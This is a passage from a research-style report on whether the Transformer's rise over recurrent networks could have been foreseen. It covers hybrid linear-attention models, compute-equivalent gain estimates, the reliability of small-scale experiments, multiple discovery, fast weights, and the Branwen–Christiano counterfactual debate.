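Several developers now combine the two kinds of memory. In Qwen3.5, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026, one layer in four uses full self-attention and the other three keep a fixed-size state. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in October 2025, uses the same proportion. The recurrent layers in both follow a variant of linear attention called the delta rule:

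S_t = S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged, and β_t is a number that the network computes for each word. If β_t is 1 and the key has length 1, the layer erases whatever the state would have returned for that key before it writes the new value. The layer can then replace outdated information instead of adding new values to old ones. Both models also multiply the old state by forget gates.

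The delta rule is close to what is needed to track swaps. The matrix in brackets could exchange two entries of the state exactly if β_t could reach 2, but β_t is usually restricted to between 0 and 1. So these layers save memory, but they don't recover all the sequential computation of an LSTM.

In Kimi Linear, three layers in four store nothing that grows with the text, which shrinks the model's memory of past words by up to three quarters. Moonshot reported that reduction, and up to six times the speed in writing text after a context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It also reported that Kimi Linear did better than a model trained in the same way with full attention in every layer.

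Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, tried a hybrid and then returned to full attention. Its models from the first half of 2025 used linear attention in seven layers out of eight, but its M2 model, released in October 2025, used full attention. The team said that hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks in smaller experiments, but at larger scale were clearly weaker on problems that require several steps of reasoning. It also found the software for linear attention less mature. MiniMax had used a higher share of linear layers and a simpler update rule than Qwen3.5 or Kimi Linear, so its experience isn't a direct test of their design, but it does show that a hybrid can match full attention on standard benchmarks and still do worse on harder problems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the full architectures of their leading models, so outsiders can't say how common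 hybrids are among them.

Looped Transformers bring back recurrence, but over depth instead of over the words, by running the text through the same layers several times. A block of 12 layers that runs ten times gives 120 successive stages with the weights of only 12 layers. Uszkoreit and Kaiser co-wrote a paper on such a design, the Universal Transformer, in 2018, a year after the original Transformer paper. Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, found that networks that reuse their layers can closely match deeper networks that don't, often with far fewer weights. They tested this on image recognition and mazes, so the result is encouraging for language but doesn't show that the approach works there. A looped model can also run more loops on longer inputs, as tracking a long series of swaps requires.

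None of these designs applies a non-linear function to the state at every word, as the LSTM does, because that would make training slow again. Kumar and Isola address this problem directly with a method for pretraining recurrent networks without recurrence. If such methods work at scale, a network could learn in parallel and still compute step by step in use.

### Which beliefs were wrong, and which were early?

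The mistake that mattered most in 2017 was treating recurrence as the natural way to represent order and distant context. Position signals and masks were enough to represent order, and trained LSTMs made little use of distant context. It was also a mistake to appeal to Turing completeness, because the theorem, though true, described networks that nobody could build. The advocates of recurrence were right about nested grammar in small models trained on limited examples, but wrong to expect that this would decide which architecture to use.

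Two other beliefs were right but early. The first was that some problems need a long chain of dependent steps. Britz and colleagues saw a hint of this when a decoder without gates did surprisingly badly, but nobody had yet stated the idea precisely enough to say which tasks a Transformer would fail on. The second was Kalchbrenner and colleagues' requirement that running time grow only in proportion to the length of the text. The Transformer didn't meet this requirement but succeeded anyway, because the sentences in translation were short. The requirement became pressing once models had to read whole books and large programs, and it is the main reason that fixed-size states have returned.

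A forecaster who held both beliefs in 2017 would have understood the Transformer's weaknesses better than most of its supporters did, and would probably have bet against it.

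## How large was the gain over recurrent networks, and would small experiments have shown it?

Whether it was a mistake to bet against the Transformer in 2017 depends partly on how far ahead of recurrent networks it was, and on whether anyone could have measured the lead with small experiments. Researchers usually express such a lead as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If training an LSTM to a certain loss takes 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and training a Transformer to the same loss takes 10¹⁷, the gain is 10. A language model's loss is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, and lower is better for both.

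### LSTMs and Transformers at small scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, separately for each architecture. For each amount of computation, they recorded the lowest loss that any model of each type had reached. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation that leading models used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times.

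These Transformers included improvements from after 2017, so Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" version without four of them. Tested separately, most of the later changes brought small gains:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Simpler rescaling, placed before each stage instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer training method, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position signals that rotate the queries and keys | 1.44 |
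| Gated feed-forward network | 1.17 |
| Different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

The four changes missing from the Retro model would improve it by a factor of 3.55 if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33. Dividing the overall gain of 7.9 over the LSTM by 1.33 leaves a factor of about 6 for the step from the LSTM to a Transformer much like the original. Most of the lead at small scale therefore came from the change of architecture.

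### Why the gain grows

The gain grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each architecture's best results, with C as the number of operations:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The powers, −0.093 and −0.067, are the scaling exponents. If they were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

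Take an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations. Its curve gives 39.7 × 10^(−1.072), or 3.36 above the minimum. The Transformer's curve reaches 3.36 at about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, so the gain is about 7. Setting the two curves equal gives the gain for any LSTM budget:

gain = C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) / 4,175 = C^0.2796 / 4,175

| LSTM's operations | Transformer's operations for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
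| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget multiplies the gain by 1.9. The published coefficients are rounded, so they give slightly smaller gains than the reported 7.9 and 29. The Retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, so its disadvantage against the modern version grows by only about 10% with each tenfold increase.

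Only the top rows of the table are close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured. Their largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Even the 29-fold figure probably relies on extending the LSTM's curve somewhat, and the 77-fold figure extends it to about 500 times the compute of the largest run. If the LSTM's exponent is slightly off, the true difference between the exponents could be a quarter smaller or larger. The gain at 10¹⁹ operations would then be about 30 or 80 instead of 49, assuming the loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays the same. The uncertainty becomes very large when the curves are extended further. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 from all the innovations they considered at 2023 budgets, but the same change in the exponents would put it anywhere between 485 and 35,860.

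### Other estimates

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of new experiments. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, 103 of them Transformers, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, training data and date. The formula assumes that using a Transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, which they estimated at 4.6%. Because loss falls so slowly with computation, this corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

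The form of this formula lets the gain grow only slightly, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with different or changing exponents, and some fitted almost as well, so their data are also compatible with faster growth.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the Transformer needed 61 times less computation to match the 2014 LSTM encoder-decoder on English–French translation, but only 9 times less to match GNMT, Google's 2016 LSTM system. Gundlach and colleagues attribute an estimate of 60 times to Ho's group, but this appears to be Hernandez and Brown's figure of 61, which Ho's paper quotes.

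*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used the computation figures in the original Transformer paper to estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. That estimate compares the Transformer with ensembles of convolutional networks, so it doesn't measure the gain over recurrent networks. It probably also overstates the gain over a single network, because an ensemble multiplies the training computation for a modest improvement. In the Transformer paper's English–German results, the base Transformer beat the best recurrent system with a sixth of the computation.

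| Estimate | Rival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2014 LSTM, no attention | 61 |
| Hernandez and Brown | GNMT, LSTM with attention | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly recurrent language models | 7.2 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Convolutional ensembles | 20–50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | LSTM with one layer, no attention | 7.9–29 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2017 | The same | 77 |

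The size of the gain also depends on the length of the text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size did, but fell behind on later ones. Gundlach's models read only 128 tokens at a time, so longer texts might have shown a larger gain. On the other hand, error signals in Gundlach's LSTMs reached back only 32 steps, which may have held them back and made the gain look larger.

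### Was the LSTM a fair rival?

The main objection to the 77-fold figure is that the LSTM used in the comparison was a weak baseline by 2017 standards. It had no attention and only one layer at every size, while the largest Transformer had 16 layers.

Gundlach and colleagues had good reason to use a single layer. The two-layer LSTMs they trained did worse at every scale and improved more slowly with computation, and earlier studies had found one layer competitive in small models. But GNMT was much deeper, so depth could improve results in a larger, carefully designed system. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that more thorough tuning might narrow the gap or even change the LSTM's exponent.

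The missing attention is a more serious problem for translation. Most of Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold gain disappeared when the Transformer was compared with GNMT, which had attention. GNMT also had more layers and two more years of improvements behind it, so attention alone doesn't account for the drop. Chen and colleagues' recurrent system later matched the big Transformer on English–French by using the Transformer's training techniques, though it trained more slowly. The gain over the best recurrent system in translation was therefore probably closer to 10-fold than to 77-fold in 2017, and smaller still once recurrent systems used the same training techniques.

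Leaving out attention probably mattered less for predicting text. In early 2017, Daniluk and colleagues had found that attention improved an LSTM language model hardly more than simple access to its three most recent outputs did. A 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, independently supports the difference in exponents. It found that Transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in modelling speech.

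### Did the trend lines break?

Participants in online discussions of AI forecasting have pointed out that published perplexities did not drop suddenly when the Transformer arrived. The best perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell fairly smoothly from 2014 onwards and kept falling at about the same rate through late 2017 and 2018, when the first Transformer language models appeared. On this view, a forecaster could have extrapolated the trend without knowing anything about architectures.

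Others reply that the Transformer changed the slope of the curve relating loss to computation. It made better use of additional computation, which encouraged developers to spend more on it, so the effect built up over years. One participant estimated from a graph of the best models' losses that the slope had changed by less than a factor of two. The exponents of Gundlach and colleagues, 0.067 and 0.093, are consistent with this estimate because they differ by a factor of about 1.4.

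But their curves also imply a large immediate difference. At 10¹⁹ operations, the LSTM's curve gives a perplexity of about 56 and the Transformer's about 29. If the best LSTMs of 2017 had been that far behind, the switch should have produced a visible jump on any benchmark where computation was the main constraint. The Penn Treebank isn't such a benchmark, because it is so small that models quickly memorise it, and success depends largely on preventing that. The smooth line there is therefore weak evidence against a large gain, though it is equally reasonable to suspect that the best LSTMs of the time were better than Gundlach's.

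Ho and colleagues tested whether progress on several benchmarks changed pace at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. They estimated how long the computation needed for a given performance took to halve before and after each date. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but its pace changed little around the other dates. Across all the dates, they found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their method lacked the statistical power to rule out a smaller one.

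A smooth trend in a benchmark's best scores can help someone predict next year's best score, but not which architecture will achieve it. The trend combines the results of whichever architectures were ahead at each point. A new architecture can overtake an old one without a jump in the best score, because the two perform equally well at the moment of overtaking.

### Could anyone have measured the gap in 2017?

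Small experiments would not have needed much computing time. Training the base Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, which eight GPUs completed in 12 hours, or about 9.5 trillion operations a second per GPU. At that speed, a run of 10¹⁶ operations takes 18 minutes on one GPU. Small models use much less of a GPU's capacity, so a realistic speed might be a tenth of that, or about three hours per run. A run of 10¹⁷ operations would then take a little over a day.

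The final experiments of Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100s, GPUs released in 2017. That is 576 GPU-hours, slightly less than it took to train the big Transformer once. Earlier in 2017, Britz and colleagues had used more than 400 times as many GPU-hours to compare recurrent translation systems. Any well-equipped laboratory could have run the comparison, though this total excludes the false starts that come before final experiments.

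Researchers lacked the knowledge to run the comparison. They needed a working Transformer and a training method that suited it, since the usual one for LSTMs seemed to fail. They also had to think of comparing slopes, when the usual practice was to compare scores at one size. Joel Hestness and colleagues published scaling curves for LSTM language models in December 2017, but they reported that changes of architecture hardly affected the exponents, so their readers would have had less reason to look for a difference in slope.

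A small experiment could therefore have helped with only one of the three kinds of foresight, predicting the outcome, and only after someone had combined the parts. Even without the slopes, it would have shown a seven-fold gain at 10¹⁶ operations, which is large enough to notice. By the fitted curves, the LSTM would be ahead only below about 10¹³ operations, which is far outside the measured range and would take a GPU seconds.

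### When small results mislead

Small experiments would have separated the Transformer less clearly from convolutional networks than from recurrent ones. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures in sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss of four of them, with the Transformer's approximate size at the top of each column. The Evolved Transformer is a variant found by automated search, and the Performer uses a form of linear attention.

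| Architecture | 16 million | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 |

At the smallest size, the Transformer was slightly worse than the Evolved Transformer and barely better than the convolutional network. Its lead over the convolutional network was 0.15 at the largest size shown. Tay and colleagues concluded that the best architecture can change with scale, and that the ordinary Transformer improved fastest overall, though it wasn't the best at every size.

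Someone with only the two smallest sizes could have compared how much each model improved between them, instead of comparing scores. The Transformer's loss fell by 0.45, the Evolved Transformer's by 0.41 and the convolutional network's by 0.40, which correctly favours the Transformer. But the Performer's loss fell by 0.44 and then nearly stopped falling, so two small sizes, though better than one, can't show whether a trend will continue.

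Some changes even look harmful when tested in small models. Sanderson and colleagues found that a model with about 50 million parameters needed roughly twice as much training when each position could attend to only some of the earlier ones. With about 110 million parameters, the same restriction made almost no difference. A laboratory that tested only the smaller model would have rejected the restriction.

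Gains also tend to disappear when others try to reproduce them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021) put many published changes to the Transformer into one software library and tested them in models with about 223 million parameters. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same library. The group asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct.

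Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer proposals and larger models. They tested 19 changes at 1.2 billion parameters (their count of 20 includes the unmodified model). Only two produced improvements that remained statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many at once. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. Among the changes that seemed to help, the ranking at the smaller size did not predict the ranking at the larger one.

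These failures are a weaker argument against a small test of the Transformer than they may seem. The best change in Zhao's experiments was well outside random variation, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Most of the other improvements were half a point or less, while repeated runs of the unmodified model differed by up to 0.4 points. A seven-fold reduction in computation is a much larger effect. The failures matter more to someone choosing among dozens of promising designs, as a forecaster in 2017 would have had to.

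Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's loss can be a poor measure of its ability. Replacing the softmax in attention with a different function raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy on 12 tests by 16 percentage points.

### Predicting large models from small ones

Heavy tuning can make small experiments more reliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found scaling curves in Transformers with as few as 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one GPU. When they tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no curve was visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. Gundlach's group tuned only the learning rate at each size, so their small LSTMs may have been further from their best performance than the fitted curves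 suggest.

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle: whether a Transformer should rescale its numbers after each stage, as the 2017 design did, or before it. They ran about 1,500 small models, using roughly as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter models. The results favoured rescaling before each stage, which is now standard practice. But the extrapolation depended on what they assumed about the minimum loss. If it was the same for both designs, the modern one stayed ahead, but if each had its own, the old one seemed to win eventually. They therefore advise trusting the curves only near the data.

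Such curves can be very accurate over short distances. *ArchSpace* (2026) predicted the loss of two modern model designs to within 0.5% at up to about ten times the largest budget used for fitting. Predicting abilities is harder, because small models often score zero on difficult tests, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models hints that make the problems easier and measuring how accuracy rises with the amount of help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method predicted how a model trained with 10²³ operations would score on a set of school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points, while the standard method was off by 13.

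To choose between designs, researchers need to rank them correctly more than they need to predict exact scores. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), from Meta, reports that tests on small versions of recommendation systems ranked proposed changes correctly with 79% to 88% less computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts from the start of two training runs which will end better. It was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for a standard curve and 50% for guessing. The runs differed in their training settings, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar architectures.

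Another approach replaces ordinary text with artificial tasks that each test one skill. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes a set of such tasks, on which one architecture may score 90% and another 5%. In Part 4.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu (2025) checked predictions based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters against results from 64 larger models, which had 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on at least a trillion tokens of text.

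The predictions largely held. For example, models had done better on the small tasks with Canon layers, which mix a little of the previous three tokens' vectors into each token's vector. At 8 billion parameters, a Transformer with these layers needed about 30% less text to reach the same score on a standard test of knowledge. Ordinary experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens had mostly failed to show this benefit. Allen-Zhu designed both the tasks and the layers, so a test on other people's designs would be stronger evidence.

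Artificial tasks can also expose faults that standard benchmarks miss. Some models with fixed-size states equalled or beat Transformers on those benchmarks, but Allen-Zhu found that they couldn't reliably recall a birth year from a passage of about 500 tokens. Earlier artificial tests differed, which made studies hard to compare, so *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) collects tests of recall, rearranging sequences and tracking changing states in a shared benchmark.

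Researchers tested designs on artificial tasks before 2017, and the results had mixed value as forecasts. The tests correctly showed that attention could retrieve information that an LSTM lost. But in 2014 the neural Turing machine also copied sequences far better than an LSTM, and it never replaced the LSTM in language work. A forecaster can learn from such tests what a design can do, but still has to judge which abilities will matter and whether the design will train quickly on real data.

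## Would someone else have found the Transformer?

An invention that several people reach independently is easier to foresee than one that depends on a single person. A forecaster needs to know only that the problem is well known, the ingredients are available and enough capable people are working on it, not who will succeed. If other groups were close to the Transformer in 2017, its arrival was predictable in this sense, even though nobody could have predicted Google's paper.

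In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley) and the planet Neptune (Adams and Leverrier). Ogburn thought some inventions were probably inevitable once their ingredients existed. Somebody was very likely to build a steamboat, for example, given the boat and the steam engine. He was less sure about the wheel, which people had probably invented only once, and he found it hard to say why the aeroplane had not come ten years earlier.

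Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further. In a 1961 paper, which the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery made by only one person needs a special explanation. Ogburn had already given one, which is that nobody has a reason to make an invention again once it is widely known. This makes Merton's hypothesis hard to refute, because any discovery made only once can be explained as one that others would have made if they hadn't heard of it first.

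Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many researchers, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given number of years. He also noted that many published findings went unnoticed and had an effect only after someone rediscovered them. A forecaster could therefore be right that someone will find a design and still be wrong by decades about when.

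### Measuring simultaneous discovery

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, offer a way to find such cases without relying on historians' lists. They set out to improve the disruption index, a common measure of how far a paper redirects research:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only the references. If the counts are 60, 20 and 20, D is 0.4. Now suppose a rival team made the same discovery slightly earlier, the paper cites the rival, and 50 of those 60 later papers cite both teams. Those 50 move from n_i to n_j, and D falls to −0.6, not counting papers that cite only the rival.

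This happened with the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass. Two papers proposed it independently in 1964, and both led to the 2013 Nobel Prize. According to the project's website, *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, the paper by Englert and Brout is in the top 3%, with a D of 0.15, while Higgs's is in the bottom 0.1%, with a D of −0.27.

The new measure uses the whole network of citations. A program follows random chains of citations and learns two vectors for each paper, a past vector for the work it builds on and a future vector for the work that builds on it. The paper's disruptiveness is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Both Higgs papers score 0.96. To find simultaneous discoveries, Kim and colleagues look for pairs of papers whose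 future vectors are closest to each other, meaning that the two papers led to similar later research.

In an earlier version of their paper, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found 18,417 candidate pairs of simultaneous discoveries. They checked 80 of the best candidates by hand and confirmed 64 as simultaneous. Only 34, fewer than half of those checked, were also independent, as they would need to be to make an invention look inevitable.

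The analysis left out papers from 2017 to 2019, so it doesn't cover the Transformer. It would also have missed any group that was working on a similar design in June 2017 and dropped it after reading Google's paper. And because the measure depends on later citations, it can only be used to test whether past discoveries were simultaneous, not to predict future ones.

### Similar designs from 2016 and 2017

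Without such a measure, the best available evidence is the dates of similar designs and what their inventors cited.

| Date | Design | How it combines positions | Link to the Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Parikh and colleagues | One layer of self-attention | Shares an inventor, Uszkoreit |
| May 2017 | Gehring and colleagues | Convolutions, with attention from decoder to encoder | Independent |
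| June 2017 | Transformer | Self-attention in every layer | – |
| July 2017 | SNAIL | Convolutions alternating with self-attention | Cites it as the model for its attention |
| November 2017 | Non-local networks | Weighted averages over a whole image or video | Cites it as related work |

*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) introduced SNAIL, which learns how to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Its inventors say they used attention in the style of Vaswani and colleagues, so it was not an independent discovery, even though it came out only a month after the Transformer. They also kept convolutions, which they saw as complementary to attention because convolutions give a network plentiful access to a limited stretch of the past, while attention lets it pick out single items from any distance.

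*Non-local Neural Networks* (2017) is a more interesting case because it drew on a separate line of work in image processing. Researchers there had long used non-local means, a method that removes noise by replacing each pixel with an average of pixels from anywhere in the image, weighted toward those with similar surroundings. The paper describes self-attention as a form of this method and says that recent neural networks for vision had overlooked it. So researchers could have reached something like self-attention through images instead of language. It is unclear whether anyone would have done so in 2017 without the Transformer, because the network's designers already knew of self-attention when they wrote the paper.

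The earlier designs are better evidence, since their inventors couldn't have copied the Transformer. Parikh's model came closest in its use of attention, but Uszkoreit worked on both that model and the Transformer, so it is weak evidence of what an outsider would have done. Facebook's convolutional network is the strongest evidence, because it already used several of the Transformer's parts and had produced results at full scale.

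To turn its convolutional model into a Transformer, Facebook's group would have had to replace the convolutions with self-attention, which Parikh had published a year before. Removing the convolutions alone would not have been enough, because the model's attention ran only from the decoder to the encoder, and the words of a sentence would have had no way to affect one another. The group would then have had to find a training method that suited the new network. Other groups may have tried something similar before June 2017 and given up. Merton said that historians rarely know about such failures.

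### Fast weights in 1991

The oldest claim to part of the Transformer belongs to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later co-invented the LSTM. In 1991 he published a design in which one network reprograms another while the two process a sequence. The weights of an ordinary network stay fixed after training. In Schmidhuber's design, training sets only the weights of a "slow" network, which then changes the "fast" weights of a second network at every step. For each input x_t, the simplest version computes

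a_t = A x_t,  b_t = B x_t

F_t = σ(F_(t-1) + a_t b_tᵀ)

y_t = F_t x_t

A and B are the slow weights, F is the table of fast weights, and σ is a function such as tanh. The second line stores the vectors a_t and b_t so that a later input resembling b_t retrieves a_t. Without σ, if F starts at zero, a is (0, 3) and b is (1, 0), then F becomes [0 0; 3 0], where the semicolon separates the rows. The input (1, 0) then returns (0, 3), and the input (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

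These equations closely resemble linear attention, the variant that replaces the Transformer's growing store of words with a state of fixed size. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved that the two are equivalent apart from normalisation, the step that makes attention weights add up to 1. Self-attention without the softmax is Schmidhuber's update, with a_t as the value and b_t as the key. The remaining differences are that linear attention has no σ and reads the table with a separate query instead of the input itself.

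The 1991 design lost little by not having a query. Ignoring σ, its weight between an earlier input x_j and the current input x_t is (B x_j) · x_t. With a separate query, the weight is (W_K x_j) · (W_Q x_t). These weights are identical for every pair of inputs if Bᵀ = W_Kᵀ W_Q, so one learned matrix can replace W_K and W_Q. Separate queries are useful mainly because they allow short keys, which reduce the computation needed to run many heads in parallel.

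The function σ was a bigger handicap because, like the tanh in an ordinary recurrent network, it forces the computation to go one step at a time. The memory had the same limited capacity as that of linear attention, and the design lacked the Transformer's multiple heads, position signals and modern training methods. It therefore anticipated the linear Transformers of 2020 much more closely than the Transformer of 2017.

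Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in being credited as first, but the equivalence is a few lines of algebra that anyone can check. It supports his claim to a memory of keys and values in which a network learns by gradient descent what to store, but not a claim to have invented the Transformer. By a looser standard, even earlier work would deserve credit, because Schlag and colleagues themselves cite memories that stored pairs of patterns in the same way decades before 1991, though with rules their designers fixed by hand.

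Researchers could have connected fast weights to attention before 2017. Schmidhuber wrote of "internal spotlights of attention" in 1993, and in 2016 Jimmy Ba and colleagues pointed out that a form of fast weights was related to Bahdanau's attention. But the Transformer's inventors came to self-attention from Bahdanau's and Parikh's work. The idea of fast weights spread later, through the Transformer. Schlag and colleagues applied the delta rule, an error-correction method from 1960, to linear attention, and Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear now use versions of that rule.

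### Why fast weights did not spread

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says that a research idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that loses can look like a failure for years.

Fast weights were poorly suited to the computers of 1991 because they needed so much memory. For vectors of 500 numbers, the table F has 250,000 entries, and the simplest training method stores a copy of it for every step. A sequence of 100 steps would need about 100 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had. An LSTM of the same width carries only about 1,000 numbers from one step to the next.

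But hardware explains only part of the delay. By the mid-2010s, researchers had GPUs that could have trained fast-weight networks of useful size. The LSTM, which also dated from the 1990s, became the standard language model on those GPUs even though its step-by-step processing suited them badly. Fast weights, with their σ, had the same fault and a much larger state, and they had no prominent success in translation or speech that might have persuaded people to accept these drawbacks. A researcher choosing between the two in 2015 had good reason to prefer the LSTM.

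Hardware probably made some replacement for recurrence likely. Networks that process a whole text at once train faster on GPUs, and this led Google, DeepMind and Facebook to move away from recurrence within a year of each other. Hardware didn't determine which design they would settle on, since convolutions and attention both run well on GPUs.

### What would have happened without the Transformer?

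In a 2021 online debate over whether technology advances in jumps, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether someone else would have found the Transformer.

Branwen argued that recurrent networks were "not a tweak or two away from Transformers". He pointed to the comparison by Kaplan and colleagues, in which LSTMs gained little from growing beyond about 100 million parameters, and said that larger ones had hardly ever appeared. He thought that without Transformers, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a giant recurrent model, seen disappointing results and stopped. Research would have continued with models below 100 million parameters, and language modelling would have become a mature technology, with further progress depending on a new idea or far more computing power. He considered this close to an observed fact,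 because no better recurrent network had appeared to sustain progress.

Christiano replied that nobody can observe such a counterfactual "by simply looking", because it depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked. He also asked which alternative history Branwen had in mind: one where nobody proposed attention in 2014, one where somebody did but it languished, or one where attention between encoder and decoder became common, as it really did, but nobody thought of self-attention. He accepted that Branwen might be right about the consequences in some of these histories, but found implausible histories less interesting. By 2017, LSTMs with attention were already popular.

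The absence of better recurrent networks is weaker evidence than Branwen suggested. After 2018, most of the people who might have looked for them were working on Transformers because, as Ogburn argued, few people search for what they already have. The limit of 100 million parameters isn't firm either. Sutskever's 2014 translation system had 384 million, although most were for its vocabulary rather than its recurrent layers.

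Training LSTMs well beyond 100 million parameters, with attention and the best current training methods, would test Branwen's argument directly. If the LSTMs stopped improving, the argument would be much stronger. The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small LSTMs fall more slowly than the Transformer's but don't flatten, which suggests that without the Transformer the same progress would have come later, once budgets had grown enough to make up the difference. Branwen could answer that budgets would not have grown, because companies spend more only when the last model has earned back its cost.

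The strongest evidence for Christiano's side would be dated drafts or code showing that another group stacked layers of self-attention before June 2017. None turned up in the research for this report, though failed or abandoned projects seldom leave public records. Two other results give indirect support. Chen and colleagues built an improved recurrent system that matched the big Transformer on English–French translation. Tay and colleagues found that a convolutional network was still improving at the size of a 738-million-parameter Transformer, where it did about as well as a Transformer with 223 million. That network took the rest of its layout from the Transformer, so it isn't a pure example of what people would have built otherwise. But it suggests that a field without self-attention could have kept improving its results, with larger models than Transformers would have needed.

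On balance, Christiano's position fits the record of 2017 better. Recurrent networks alone might well have stalled, but researchers were already moving away from them, and papers on self-attention had already appeared. A delay of a few years seems more likely than a lasting plateau. Its length is mostly guesswork, because it depends on how many capable groups it takes to solve a problem in a given time, which Merton said nobody knows.

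### Inventing the Transformer in hindsight

In *You Could've Invented Transformers* (2025), Branwen sketched how someone could have reasoned their way to the Transformer. He proposed a tutorial in which each step fixes a fault in the previous one.

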